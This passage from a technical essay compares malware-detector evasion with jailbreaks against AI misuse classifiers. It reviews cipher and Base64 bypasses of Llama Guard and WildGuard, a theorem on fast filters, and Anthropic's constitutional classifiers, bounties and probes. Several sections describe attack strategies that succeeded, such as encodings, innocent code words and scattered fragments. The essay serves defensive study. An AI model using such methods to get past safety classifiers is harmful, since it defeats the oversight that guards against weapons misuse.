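| Base64 | 2.55% | 98.74% |
| Caesar cipher | 4.84% | 84.91% |
| Zulu | 32.73% | 76.33% |

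The further training must also have helped a great deal, so the lack of decoding wasn't the only reason the guard failed. With that training alone and no decoding step, the guard flagged about 92% of requests across all ten types of attack. Even a perfect score on the other seven types would contribute only 70 percentage points, so the guard must have flagged at least 74% of the Base64, Caesar and Zulu requests on average. It may have learned to read them, or merely to flag anything that looked like them. Either way, the original weakness was real, but it wasn't a fixed limit of the model.

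Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Unread or Unenforced?*, found a similar weakness in Llama Guard 3 and in WildGuard, another public guard. Neither blocked more than 2 of 100 harmful requests under any genuine cipher. WildGuard flagged plain text readily, blocking 45 of 100 harmless requests on the same topics, so it was much less likely to block a harmful request in cipher than a harmless one in plain text.

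Part of the reason may be that the guards can't decode the encoded text. Zhang, Feng and colleagues tried 19 ways of altering text and checked whether the general-purpose model behind each guard could recover the original. Llama Guard's model couldn't do this at all for 12 of them, and WildGuard's couldn't for 14. Wei and colleagues predicted this situation for filters, but Zhang, Feng and colleagues say they could not measure whether the guards themselves had decoded any of the ciphers.

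When the researchers inserted invisible characters into the text, both guards still blocked most harmful requests. In about 7 or 8 cases per 100, however, the guard returned "safe" even though a sign of the harmful content could be recovered from its internal values. This looks like the other kind of failure, mismatched generalization, inside a separate classifier. But the measurement is a correlation, so it doesn't establish that the guard could have used that information in its verdict.

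Classifiers can also differ on the same text. When 100 harmful requests were written in full-width characters, the wide letter forms common in East Asian typesetting, Llama Guard blocked 85 and WildGuard blocked none. A failure in one classifier is therefore poor evidence about another, and neither of these is the kind of system the leading AI companies describe using.

### A theorem about fast filters

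A better guard might close these gaps, but for some models, no filter that uses much less compute than the model can be good enough. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves this under a standard cryptographic assumption.

The theorem about input filters shows that any language model can be modified to respond to disguised harmful prompts almost exactly as the original would respond to the same prompts undisguised. For any sufficiently varied source of ordinary prompts, the modification and the disguise can be chosen so that no filter that runs much faster than the model can reliably tell the disguised prompts from ordinary ones.

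The theorem assumes that time-lock puzzles exist. A time-lock puzzle is a sealed message that anyone can create quickly but that takes a set amount of computation to open. The steps must be done in sequence, so using more computers doesn't help. The proof relies on a puzzle that Rivest and colleagues proposed in 1996, which requires a long series of squarings. Cryptographers have found no general shortcut in decades of work, but nobody has proved that none exists. The model has enough time to open the puzzle and a fast filter doesn't, so the theorem is a precise version of the argument about low-compute filters and capable models.

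To state it more exactly, let M be the original model, M′ the modified one and G the source of ordinary prompts. Let G′(m) be the source of prompts that conceal a harmful prompt m. The number t sets how many steps the puzzle takes, and the model has to be able to afford about that many per token. The security parameter λ sets the size of the cryptographic problem. For some fixed ε between 0 and 1, the theorem guarantees three things:

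- M′ responds to prompts from G′(m) with nearly the same distribution of answers as M gives to m.
- M′ behaves exactly like M on ordinary prompts from G, except with a probability that shrinks as λ grows.
- Any filter that runs in o(t^ε) steps does better than guessing at telling G from G′(m) only by a margin that shrinks as λ grows.

"Much faster" means that the filter's running time is o(t^ε), so it grows more slowly than t^ε. The theorem doesn't specify ε, but if it were ½, then t^ε would be 1,000 for a puzzle of a million steps, and the filter would have less than about a thousandth of the model's time.

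This restriction on the filter is severe. A classifier that uses a fixed share of the model's computation t, even 1%, falls outside the formal theorem, because a fixed share of t eventually exceeds t^ε for any ε below 1. Anthropic reported that its improved 2025 classifiers added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. The theorem therefore applies more directly to filters that use very little computation than to classifiers of that size.

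Ball and colleagues also have versions of their result that cover slower filters. If the model and the attacker share a secret key, or the attacker can use the model's public key, no polynomial-time filter can detect the disguised prompts. A polynomial-time filter is one whose running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, which is the usual standard for a feasible computation. But these versions require a model that cooperates with attackers.

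Ball and colleagues prove a different theorem for output filters. The filter may use more computation than the model, as long as it runs in polynomial time, and it receives both the prompt and the answer. For any model, there is a second model and a standard of harm such that the second model's answers are harmful by that standard, but no such filter can tell them from the first model's answers. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) restates the result and points out that the standard of harm depends on the answer alone, so the filter has more information than the standard uses.

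The judge's advantage is unlimited time. In the strongest version of the proof, recovering the harmful content takes an exponential number of steps, so no real user could do it either. A user could solve an easier puzzle, but the theorem would then rule out only filters with much less time than that user. Ball and colleagues also note that output filtering is trivial where harm is easy to recognise. A dangerous recipe in Base64 can be decoded in a moment and is then easy to recognise, so the theorem hardly applies to it.

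Both theorems prove that hard cases exist, but not that a common encoding defeats any deployed classifier. Reversing Base64 takes almost no computation, so a filter that misses a Base64 request lacks the training or software to decode it, not the time. Ball and colleagues accept that the models in their proofs may behave in contrived ways, but they argue that contrived weaknesses in cryptography have often led to real attacks. They cite the 2016 theft of more than $60 million from an Ethereum contract through a flaw that had seemed artificial.

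That reply already has some support. According to Zhang, Feng and colleagues, researchers led by Fairoze started from an impossibility result of this kind and designed prompts that got past four production systems and fourteen public guards. This suggests that the theoretical gap can be exploited, but it isn't evidence about ordinary encodings, because the prompts were built specifically to exceed what a limited filter could decipher.

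### Anthropic's public test

The most relevant evidence from a company's own classifiers comes from February 2025, when Anthropic invited the public to attack a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet protected by its constitutional classifiers. Participants had a week to get detailed answers to eight questions about chemical weapons, and Anthropic offered a prize for a universal jailbreak.

Anthropic counted as participants only the 339 people who passed at least one question. They held more than 300,000 chats and spent about 3,700 hours on the task. In total, 13,960 people tried the system, in more than 800,000 chats. Nobody passed all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two days. Anthropic judged that one of them had found a universal jailbreak. Another came close to finding one, but had to give the model parts of an answer to pass the final question.

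Anthropic reported that ciphers and encodings were among the most successful strategies, and that attackers used them to get around the output classifier. This fits the argument about who does the decoding, since a user can turn an encoded answer back into plain text. Another listed strategy, replacing harmful words with innocent ones, exploits the same weakness without a formal encoding.

But Anthropic didn't report what share each strategy accounted for. The list also includes role play and prompt injection (inserting text that the model mistakes for legitimate instructions), and Anthropic didn't specify which methods the universal jailbreak used, so encodings might have been essential to it or irrelevant. The test therefore shows that encodings helped some attackers against a serious classifier, but not how often they worked.

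The attackers also had two advantages. They could use an automated grader to check whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas a real criminal would have to find out by trying to follow it. And Anthropic left the classifiers unchanged all week, although in normal operation it could have investigated users who kept triggering them and updated the classifiers in response. Entrants in the malware competition also received a verdict on each file and worked against detectors that didn't change.

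### Whether anyone has tested both together

No published study appears to have tested malware detectors and misuse classifiers together. In the closest study, *Cloak and Detonate*, Ji, Xu and colleagues (2026) used malware-style packing to get malicious add-ons for AI agents past both pattern-matching and language-model scanners, but those scanners inspect software packages rather than conversations. The comparison therefore relies on separate evidence for each kind of filter, with different attackers, thresholds and definitions of success. The 2020 results can suggest where to look for a weakness in a misuse classifier, but they aren't enough to estimate its failure rate.

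## The case that misuse classifiers differ

None of the detectors in the 2020 competition could decode the malware inside the winning team's droppers. A misuse classifier is usually a language model, so it may have learned some of the same encodings as the model it guards. Even when it can't decode a message, it can often detect that a user is trying to set up a code, and developers can train it to block the attempt. An attacker then needs an encoding that the guarded model can decode and the classifier can't, and has to introduce it without the classifier detecting the attempt.

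### Classifiers that can read an encoding

Ember would count each of the four byte values in "Y2F0", the Base64 form of "cat", once. None of its features connects those values with "cat". A language model can learn the connection from its training text, and a classifier built from that model can inherit it.

How much decoding ability a classifier inherits depends on the model it is built from. *Unread or Unenforced?*, discussed above, treats the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 as the model behind Llama Guard 3. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) found that the version of this model trained to follow instructions can't decode Base64. This fits with Llama Guard 3 flagging under 3% of harmful requests in Base64. None of the models in the 2026 experiment, including one with 32 billion parameters, could decode ROT13, a Caesar cipher that shifts each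 letter by 13 places.

Some filters represent the meaning of a text but cannot read encoded text. *Reflex-Guard* (2026) describes a fast filter that, like Ember, uses decision trees. Its trees take as input an embedding, which is a list of numbers that represents a text's meaning. The filter caught 7 of 100 harmful Base64 requests when they were still encoded, and all 100 when ordinary software decoded them first.

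Those failures come from small models and fast filters, and a developer can use a larger classifier. Sharma and colleagues built their prototype classifiers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the same model that the classifiers guarded. The classifiers therefore started with the same knowledge of encodings as their target, which is close to the "safety-capability parity" that Wei and colleagues had called for, but they were expensive. The later version used the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku to guard a newer Sonnet, which cut the cost but may have left the classifier less capable than the model it guarded.

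### How Anthropic built its first classifiers

The method that Sharma and colleagues published in January 2025 starts with a constitution, which lists forbidden content, such as how to obtain or produce chemical weapons, and permitted content, such as high-school chemistry and the safe handling of household products. In the example from Anthropic's announcement, recipes for mustard are allowed but recipes for mustard gas are not.

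A language model then writes requests that cover both lists, along with harmful and harmless answers. The researchers use a model without refusal training because an ordinary chatbot would refuse to write many of the harmful examples. Another model removes any remaining refusals.

The next step, augmentation, rewrites these examples in many forms while keeping their meaning. Models translate and paraphrase them, recast them in the style of known jailbreaks, and combine several such changes. A harmful request keeps its label in every form, so the classifier can't rely on one language or style of wording to recognise it. Training with more of these transformations generally made the classifiers more robust. This supports the view that training can teach a classifier to recognise disguised requests, but it also suggests that a language model doesn't do so automatically.

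Harmless examples come from the permitted list and from requests that contractors wrote. They affect security as well as convenience, because if a classifier flags ordinary chemistry as weapons chemistry, its operator has to raise the threshold to avoid false alarms, and more attacks get through. Adding the examples from the permitted list improved robustness by more than 40%.

The researchers also trained the prototype on attacks generated by a language model, balanced with harmless questions about dangerous subjects. Together these made up less than 2% of the training examples. The researchers left both out of the later version because the supposedly harmless questions were too close to the forbidden categories and interfered with training.

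The researchers built the input classifier by putting each request inside a template that explains the task, then training the model to complete the template with a verdict. This worked better than adding a separate scoring layer to the model. They suggest this is partly because predicting words lets the classifier make better use of what it has already learned about language.

The output classifier does use a separate scoring layer, since it has to produce a score after every token. Its training minimises

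L = λ · L_text + Σₖ BCE(y, pₖ)

where y is 1 if the complete answer is harmful and 0 if it isn't, and pₖ is the classifier's estimate after k tokens. BCE, or binary cross-entropy, is a penalty that grows as the estimate moves away from the correct label. L_text is the ordinary penalty for predicting the next token badly, and λ sets its weight. Keeping that term helps preserve the model's knowledge of language while it learns to classify.

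The estimate itself changes during training. If sₖ is the raw score after token k, then

pₖ = (1 − ω) · sₖ + ω · max(s₁, …, sₖ)

The weight ω rises from 0 to 1 over the first three-quarters of training. At the start, every token's score contributes directly, which keeps training stable. By the end, only the highest score so far matters. For raw scores of 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2, the final estimates would be 0.1, 0.7 and 0.7. This matches the system in use, where a low score can't restart an answer that an earlier score has stopped.

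Other developers have built similar classifiers. *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes one that checks the request and then labels each token of the answer as safe, unsafe or potentially controversial.

### Treating a code as a warning sign

An output classifier can't interpret a private code, so Sharma and colleagues trained the input classifier to block requests that try to set one up or that ask for an answer nobody could understand without seeing the request. Under its template, the input classifier should flag any attempt to teach the model a cipher or a new language, regardless of the message's content, and any text that is completely unintelligible.

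An input classifier can flag a code that the user sets up in the conversation, which partly answers Glukhov and colleagues' proof. A standard encoding needs less explanation, but it is easier to recognise. Cunningham and colleagues point out that many disguised answers, including those in Base64, can be understood without seeing the request.

Microsoft has a similar rule in Prompt Shields, its service for detecting attacks on language models. The documentation lists encoding attacks as one of four kinds of user attack. These include requests for encoded output, such as a user asking to talk only in URL encoding, the scheme that web addresses use for special characters. The documentation shows that a second company uses this policy, but it gives no detection rates to show whether the policy works.

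Language models don't necessarily learn to flag codes without being trained to. Zhang and colleagues found little evidence that Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard block text merely because it looks encoded. They also placed ordinary requests inside the wording they used to introduce each encoding, and found that this wording had only a small effect on what the guards blocked.

Malware detectors have treated packing as suspicious for years, with mixed results. Packing a file raised the malware score that needforspeed gave it. But software companies also pack legitimate programs to make them smaller or harder to copy, so such a detector will flag some of them. Programmers, students and puzzle fans similarly have ordinary reasons to ask a chatbot about encodings. Microsoft offers a security feature that converts outside documents to Base64 so that the model treats them as less trustworthy. Microsoft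 also suggests that customers who get too many false alarms from Prompt Shields record the flags without blocking anything.

The tactic also encourages attackers to find a less obvious disguise. In the competition, the Paraná team abandoned packers for a dropper with an ordinary-looking import list. Cunningham and colleagues describe attackers who got past the first generation of constitutional classifiers by using metaphors or referring to chemicals as food flavourings. Others scattered pieces of a request through a block of computer code and had the model reassemble them. None of these disguises looks much like a cipher at first. But the model often reassembled the scattered pieces in a way that did resemble a cipher, so a classifier that also received the answer had another chance to flag it.

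Some developers try to avoid false alarms by ensuring that an encoding doesn't indicate whether a training example is harmful. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes applying Base64, hexadecimal and other transformations to both harmful and harmless training examples. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026) does the same with disguises common in Russian-language attacks, using a model of only 0.6 billion parameters. *SingGuard-NSFA* (2026) pairs a request to decode and carry out a malicious Base64 instruction with one to decode and display a greeting. A classifier trained this way has to find some other difference between the examples, ideally their meaning, but a small model may not be able to recover that meaning.

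### The bug bounty

Sharma and colleagues recruited paid attackers for the prototype through HackerOne, a company that runs bug-bounty programmes, and invited 405 of 800 applicants. Of these, 183 were active, meaning they sent at least 15 requests and the classifiers blocked them at least three times. Participants had two months to get answers to ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, for up to $15,000 per successful report.

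The researchers estimated the total effort at 4,720 hours, with a 90% confidence interval from 3,242 to 7,417. Anthropic's more cautious figure of over 3,000 hours corresponds to the lower end of that interval. The estimate relies partly on the hours participants reported, which may be too high.

None of the 113 reports contained a universal jailbreak, which would have had to answer all ten questions with at least half the detail that a model without safeguards would give. Nine reports met that standard on more than six questions. When the researchers required full detail, no report succeeded on more than five. One report had at first seemed to succeed on all ten, but this was because of a software error that kept sending text, up to 128 tokens, after the classifier had flagged the answer.

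Participants tried encodings, but the most serious reports mostly involved two other strategies, which were paraphrasing a question until it sounded harmless and getting very long answers. The automated grader gave long answers points for mentioning many relevant terms. Sharma and colleagues conclude that attackers mostly exploited the grading rather than the classifiers.

This is good evidence that encodings didn't easily defeat the prototype. But the prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, and a filter that refuses that much can stop many attacks without being good at telling them apart from harmless requests. That rate is far above the malware competition's 1% limit on false positives.

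Defenders did less well in later tests with more practical thresholds. The public test in February 2025 produced one universal jailbreak. Cunningham and colleagues then ran another bounty against a system that also paired an input classifier with an output classifier, and that refused only 0.073% of real traffic. After an average of 27 hours each, attackers found four jailbreaks that got the model to answer all the target questions with at least half the detail of an unprotected model's answers. The comparison isn't exact because the questions and the guarded model had changed, but it suggests that some of the prototype's strength came from refusing too much.

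### The automated test

The earlier figure of fewer than 5% successful attacks comes from testing the later version on about 10,000 synthetic jailbreak attempts concerning chemical weapons. Sharma and colleagues created these by combining known attack styles, methods from their own testing, and changes to the text, including ciphers and translation. A language model converted any encoded answers into plain English before grading, so an attack could count as successful even if its answer was in Base64.

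| Measure | Without classifiers | With the later classifiers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Successful jailbreak attempts | 86% | 4.4% |
| Refusals of ordinary traffic | baseline | 0.38 percentage points higher |
| Computation | baseline | 23.7% higher |

The researchers measured refusals on 5,000 real conversations. The increase of 0.38 percentage points amounted to 19 extra refusals and wasn't statistically significant. The classifiers made more errors on harder material. They wrongly flagged 1.5% of the chemistry questions in MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, but 26% of those in GPQA, which are written at graduate level. Larger classifiers made fewer such errors at the same level of robustness, so the errors seem to come partly from misunderstanding the questions.

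An answer might also have revealed harmful information before it was stopped. The researchers cut each answer at the point where the output classifier would have stopped it, and found that 117 of the partial answers, a little over 1% of all attempts, were still harmful.

The developers wrote this test themselves, which is an obvious weakness. They knew which disguises their classifiers had trained on, and no attacker was adapting to the system's replies. They reduced the problem by setting aside 5,681 attempts that used attack styles and transformations absent from the augmentation. Their paper reports that the system blocked over 95% of these held-out attempts, while Anthropic's announcement gives that figure for all 10,000. Either way, larger input classifiers lost less of their accuracy on unfamiliar disguises, as one would expect if reading ability matters.

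### A test by outsiders

*Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters* (Xin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) provides evidence that doesn't depend on a developer's own tests. The research group, led from the CISPA research centre in Germany, ran published attacks against six filters. One attack, CodeChameleon, encrypts a harmful request and presents it as a programming task, with the decryption function included. The table covers five of the filters and gives the share of items each flagged. The encrypted requests are those aimed at GPT-4o.

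| Filter | Plain harmful requests | Plain harmless requests | Encrypted harmful requests |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI's moderation service | 77% | 5% | 10% |
| Llama Guard | 96% | 6% | 39% |
| InjecGuard | 47% | 6% | 100% |
| PromptGuard | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| OpenAI's o3 | 99% | 14% | 97% |

The filters differ widely on the same attack. PromptGuard's perfect score is uninformative because it flagged every harmless request too. This weakens the paper's general finding that at least one filter could detect nearly every attack. InjecGuard, a filter for malicious instructions, caught every encrypted request but fewer than half of the plain ones, so it was probably responding to the form of the attack rather than the harm in it.

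The result for o3 is the best evidence here that a capable language model can catch harmful requests when they are encoded. The researchers used o3, a general reasoning model, as a filter without special training, and it flagged 97% to 99% of the encrypted requests across the models they attacked. It may have decrypted the requests, since CodeChameleon supplies the means, much as a dropper carries its own decoder. It may also have found the combination of encryption and a programming task suspicious. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations because the harmless requests in the comparison weren't encrypted.

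Using a model like o3 on every request would be slow, since the researchers found that o3 took more than 250 times as long per item as Llama Guard. It also wrongly flagged more than twice as many harmless requests. The attacks were also published methods that their inventors had mostly aimed at models without filters, whereas the Paraná team kept changing its malware until all three detectors failed.

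Checking the model's answers helped even a weak filter. OpenAI's moderation service flagged only 10% of the encrypted requests to GPT-4o but 59% of the answers. A malware scanner that examines a file only before it runs cannot make a similar second check.

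## Can the filter see what is decoded behind it?

Defenders can counter an encoding by having the filter decode the content or by running the filter after the content has been decoded. Malware researchers proposed both remedies after the 2020 competition, and both are slow and open to evasion. Running the filter after decoding takes much less extra computation with a language model, because the model already has to interpret a request to answer it.

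### The remedies proposed in 2020

Only the Paraná team got all 50 samples past PEberus. Quiring and colleagues report that forged signatures worked on 18% of files and padding chosen by an automated search never did. One of PEberus's models was monotonic, meaning that more of any feature could raise a file's malware score but never lower it, so an attacker couldn't dilute the evidence against a file by adding harmless material. This safeguard didn't help against encoding, which removes evidence by replacing the byte sequences that the model counted.

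Quiring and colleagues attributed their losses to relying on static analysis alone, and suggested adding dynamic analysis. The competition offers some evidence that this would have worked. A modified file earned points only if it left the same traces in the organisers' sandbox as the original, so a detector with access to those traces would have had as much evidence against the encoded version as against the plain one. However, entrants, unlike real malware authors, had no reason to hide a file's behaviour from the sandbox, because such a file would have earned no points.

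Ceschin and colleagues proposed that detectors extract any program embedded in a file, try to guess the XOR key, and classify the decoded result. They also suggested examining the dropper's own instructions, since all their droppers did the same things before releasing the malware. They expected attackers to respond by filling droppers with instructions that never run, much as Ceschin's team had done with imports.

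The five-second limit left a detector little time to decode embedded data. A detector has to parse a file before it can extract anything, and the Paraná team's first parsing software took more than five seconds on some files. Its replacement took about two seconds on the same files. In the remaining three seconds, a detector would have had to find the embedded data, work out how it was encoded, decode it and measure its features. A one-byte XOR key is quick to guess, but the attacker could have used another encoding or several layers, and checking for each possibility takes more time.

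A sandbox needs longer because it has to start the program and wait for it to do something. Ceschin and colleagues called the limit artificial but acknowledged that it represented the speed real products need. Someone who opens an e-mail attachment won't wait several minutes for a result.

### Malware detection since 2020

Static detectors still do badly on some collections of obfuscated malware, meaning malware that someone has altered to make it harder to analyse. Vieira, Vitorino and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Learning Transferability for Malware Detection*, trained decision-tree detectors on EMBER's features and tested them on several other collections. The table gives the share of malware that their main detector caught at a 1% FPR:

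| Test collection | Malware caught |
| --- | --- |
| Files from the same sources as the training data | 97.50% |
| TRITIUM, ordinary malware from 2022 | 96.28% |
| SOREL-20M, a large general collection | 35.46% |
| ERMDS, obfuscated programs from 2022 | 9.36% |

On ERMDS, a randomly chosen malicious file scored higher than a randomly chosen harmless one only 55% of the time, where chance would give 50%. Obfuscation probably doesn't explain the whole drop, because the detector also did badly on SOREL-20M, which wasn't built around obfuscated files. Vieira and colleagues suspect the collections differ in other ways too.

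Training on one collection's obfuscated files didn't make the detector better at recognising malware in general. When the researchers added ERMDS to the training data, the same type of detector caught 96.90% of malware in the enlarged collection's own test set, but its catch rate on SOREL-20M fell from 35.46% to 6.04%.

Results were less extreme on the evasive files in EMBER2024, which every antivirus product missed at first. Joyce and colleagues trained a separate detector for each file type. On their combined measure of precision and catch rate, these detectors scored 0.85 on evasive programs for Microsoft's .NET platform, 0.66 on evasive 32-bit Windows programs and 0.47 on evasive 64-bit ones. All three scored above 0.99 on ordinary files. Some of the variation may come from differences in how rare the evasive files were, because rarity lowers this score. They made up 2.6%, 1.8% and 1.3%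 of the three test sets respectively. The results also aren't broken down by whether a file was packed, so it's unclear how much of the difficulty came from hidden contents.

A newer ranking is more favorable to static analysis but does not address the problem of hidden contents. *EXE-Bench* (Ponte, Gibert and colleagues, 2026) compared 30 static detectors on accuracy, performance on later malware, resistance to attack and speed. The top-ranked detector used Ember's design and scored 0.80 out of 1 for resistance to attack, although that design was the easiest of the three to evade in 2020. MalConv, which learns from raw bytes, scored 0.18.

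But the attacks only overwrote part of a file's header or inserted extra material, and the researchers applied them to 5,000 programs chosen because they were not packed. The ranking is good evidence that hand-picked features withstand padding better than most of the alternatives, but it provides no evidence about droppers or encoded contents. Ponte and colleagues left out dynamic analysis because of the resources it requires.

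Packing is weak evidence of malware. *PackHero* (2025) cites a study in which 54% of harmless programs and 58% of malicious ones were packed. But static analysis finds little other evidence in a packed file, because it can examine only the unpacking routine and a block of compressed or encrypted data (*Adversarially Robust Assembly Language Model for Packed Executables Detection*, 2025).

Researchers have also tried giving language models a program's code, often after decompiling it, which means translating it back into something like the original source code. *A First Look at System One Decision Models for Malware Detection* (2026) describes models trained on about 800,000 programs. The best model ranked a malicious program above a harmless one 99.6% of the time. But Chawla and Prasad (2026), in *A Decompilation-Driven Framework for Malware Detection with Large Language Models*, found that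 language models were not yet robust enough to replace antivirus software, and that even a specially trained model did notably worse on newer malware.

Obfuscation also disrupts this method. Radey, West and Fawaz (2026), in *Challenges and Future Directions in Agentic Reverse Engineering Systems*, cite a study in which two common obfuscation techniques each cut the success rate of decompilation by more than 70%. They add that many studies of language models leave out obfuscated programs. Even a perfect decompiler would recover only the dropper's own code, leaving the malware inside it as encoded data.

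Microsoft's *Project Ire autonomously identifies malware at scale* introduced a more ambitious system, which investigates files without human help. TechRepublic's *Project Ire* reports that in a test on difficult files, 89% of the files the system flagged were malware, but it found only about 26% of the malware present. Microsoft hopes the system will eventually detect new malware directly in a computer's memory, where a program's contents are already decoded.

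Running the program is still the most direct remedy. *Automated Malware Family Classification using Weighted Hierarchical Ensembles of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that packing affects behavioural evidence less than static features, but that collecting this evidence takes substantial resources and some malware can detect a sandbox. According to Radey and colleagues, hostile programs often use time limits to prevent monitoring, and some download or decrypt further parts only while running. *A Large Language Model Approach to Generating Bypass Rules for Malware Evasion* (2026) lists several countermeasures, including locating the evasive code and changing the sandbox so that malware reveals more of its behaviour.

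Running every file takes too many resources, so a natural compromise is to run only the suspicious ones. *Delphi Scanner* (2026) proposes a fast static detector that would send doubtful or high-entropy files to a sandbox. The detector catches packed malware less often than unpacked malware. Its entropy rule might also miss some droppers, because Base64 limits the entropy of the data it encodes. If the detector confidently passes a malicious file as harmless, the file never reaches the sandbox, so the sandbox can't correct the mistake.

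Static detection is still a fast first check, as it was in 2020, and it still works poorly on contents it can't decode. The remedies that Quiring, Ceschin and their colleagues suggested remain the obvious ones, but nobody has reduced their computation enough to run them on every file.

### Giving the classifier the whole exchange

Anthropic's first constitutional classifiers had a related problem, because neither received both the request and the answer. Cunningham and colleagues describe two kinds of attack that exploited this. Reconstruction attacks scattered pieces of harmful text for the guarded model to reassemble, and output obfuscation attacks had the model disguise its answer.

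The exchange classifier addresses both by checking the answer alongside the request, including any explanation of a private code. A static malware detector also receives the decoding instructions, since the dropper's file contains both the encoded malware and the routine that decodes it. But the detector can't use the routine, because it only measures the file. A sufficiently capable language model can sometimes follow a user's instructions for decoding a text.

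Seeing the request probably helps less with standard encodings, since a classifier that can read Base64 can understand the answer without it. If the classifier can't read Base64, the request may help it flag the conversation as suspicious, but it still can't read the answer. The exchange classifier therefore seems most useful against metaphors, code words and scattered text, none of which closely resembles the encodings that beat PEberus.

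Cunningham and colleagues then reduced the computation needed by using a two-stage cascade. A small model screened all traffic, and the second classifier, based on Claude Haiku 4.5, was about three times its size. Together with more efficient software and newer models, the cascade used less than a fifth of the computation of the single exchange classifier. The small model accounted for about 77% of the cascade's computation because it ran on everything.

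Like the plan to send suspicious files to a sandbox, the cascade depends on its first stage, so the larger classifier can't catch a disguised request that the small model doesn't flag. Cunningham and colleagues set the small model's threshold low enough to flag the vast majority of attacks in their internal tests. This reduces the risk from disguises like the ones tested, but not necessarily from new ones.

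### Reading the guarded model's activations

The final system replaces the small model with an activation probe. When a language model processes a token, each of its layers produces a list of numbers, called activations, that later layers use to continue the computation. The activations reflect what the model has worked out so far about the request and its own answer. Normally the system discards them after use. A probe takes them as its input and estimates whether the exchange is harmful:

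p(y = 1 | x₁, …, xₜ) = σ(Wᵀψₜ + b)

Here x₁ to xₜ are the tokens up to position t, and y = 1 means that the exchange contains harmful content. The left side is the estimated probability that y = 1, given those tokens. The activations at token t, from all layers, are joined into one list, ψₜ. W is a list of weights, one for each activation, and b is a constant. The probe learns both in training. Wᵀψₜ is the sum of the activations, each multiplied by its weight.

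The function σ turns the total, z, into a probability:

σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

The constant e is about 2.718. A total of 0 gives a probability of 0.5, a total of 2 gives 0.88, and a total of −3 gives 0.05. The total before this conversion is called a logit.

A probe takes very little computation because it reads activations the guarded model has already computed. Cunningham and colleagues use Google's open model Gemma 3 as an example. A probe on every layer of its 27-billion-parameter version would need about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters would need about 8 billion, more than 20,000 times as many.

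A probe that reacted to single tokens would raise many false alarms, so the researchers averaged its logits over 16 consecutive tokens during training. After training, they instead used a running average that gives more weight to recent tokens.

They also had to deal with labels that apply to a whole exchange. Suppose two exchanges begin with the same harmless text, and only one later becomes harmful. Ordinary training would push the probe towards a probability of 0.5 for the shared beginning, even though it is harmless in both. The researchers avoided this by weighting the penalty at each token:

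wₜ = exp(z̄ₜ / τ) / Σₛ exp(z̄ₛ / τ)

Here wₜ is the weight of the penalty at token t, and z̄ₜ is the averaged logit there. The function exp raises e to a power, and the sum in the denominator runs over the token positions s that count in training. The setting τ controls how strongly the weights favour high scores, and the researchers set it to 1. A token with an averaged logit of 3 then gets about 400 times the weight of a token with −3. The harmless beginning gets little weight, so the probe can rate it as harmless without a large penalty. A confident false alarm in a harmless exchange gets a heavy penalty, as it should, because one flag stops the whole answer.

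The researchers tested the probe on about 7,000 exchanges from earlier attacks, all by people whose attempts they had not used in training. With every classifier's threshold set to flag 0.1% of ordinary conversations in a public collection, the probe missed about 1.4% of attacks. It did better than the cascade's small model and almost as well as its larger classifier, but it flagged more harmless scientific requests.

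In the production system, the probe monitors every exchange. If its score passes a threshold, the system calls on a separate classifier, also based on Claude Haiku 4.5, and combines the two results:

z_final = 0.55 · z_probe + 0.45 · z_classifier

Here z_probe and z_classifier are the logits from the probe and the separate classifier, and z_final is the combined logit used to decide whether to block the exchange. If the probe gives 2 and the classifier gives −1, the combined logit is 0.65, a probability of about 66%. The probe's slightly larger weight matters little, since the researchers found that equal weights worked almost as well.

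Combining the probe with a separate classifier worked better than using either alone. The probe's scores also agreed less with the classifier's scores than the scores of two separate classifiers agreed with each other, which suggests that the probe uses somewhat different evidence. An attack that gets past one is therefore less likely to get past the other.

But both check an exchange only if the probe flags it first. In a month of real traffic on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the probe passed about 5.5% of exchanges to the separate classifier, so only the probe checked the other 94.5%. Anthropic estimates that the whole system would add about 1% to the computation needed to run Claude Opus 4.

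### Vulnerabilities found in the new systems

Cunningham and colleagues tested each design by paying people to attack it. They counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it answered more than five of eight forbidden questions with at least half the detail that a model without safeguards would give. To allow for different amounts of testing, they divided the number of these vulnerabilities by the number of queries from the attackers:

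| System | Guarded model | High-risk vulnerabilities | Queries | Vulnerabilities per thousand queries |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Separate input and output classifiers | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.01871 |
| Exchange classifier | Claude Opus 4 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.00885 |
| Two-stage cascade | Claude Opus 4 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.00878 |
| Production system with probe | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.00505 |

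The production system's vulnerability rate is about a quarter of the rate for the older, separate classifiers, but it is based on a single vulnerability. At the separate classifiers' rate, 198,000 queries would have produced 3.7 vulnerabilities on average. If vulnerabilities turned up independently and at random, there would still be about a 12% chance of finding no more than one. The same calculation gives a 21% chance of finding two or fewer in the exchange classifier's 226,000 queries.

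The evidence is stronger for the three newer designs together. They had eight vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries, less than half the older rate, and a gap this large would arise by chance only about one time in twenty. Checking the whole exchange therefore probably helped. The figures can't establish that the probe improved security further, since one more vulnerability in the production system would have put its rate above the cascade's.

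The guarded models also differed between the tests, and a newer model might refuse more attacks or follow disguised requests better. Cunningham and colleagues think this had little effect on the first comparison, because earlier work found that security depended mainly on the classifiers.

For the cascade and the production system, they also replaced four of the eight questions, gave attackers sample questions with marking schemes, and raised the rewards for attacks that worked on every question. Attackers no longer had to spend credits on queries, which may have encouraged them to send more unpromising ones. Those extra queries would lower the number of vulnerabilities per query without making the system safer.

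Bounty participants also failed to find an attack that got the cascade to answer every question in nearly as much detail as an unguarded model. Specialists working outside the bounty found one, with considerable effort and automated tools. Cunningham and colleagues report no such success against the production system.

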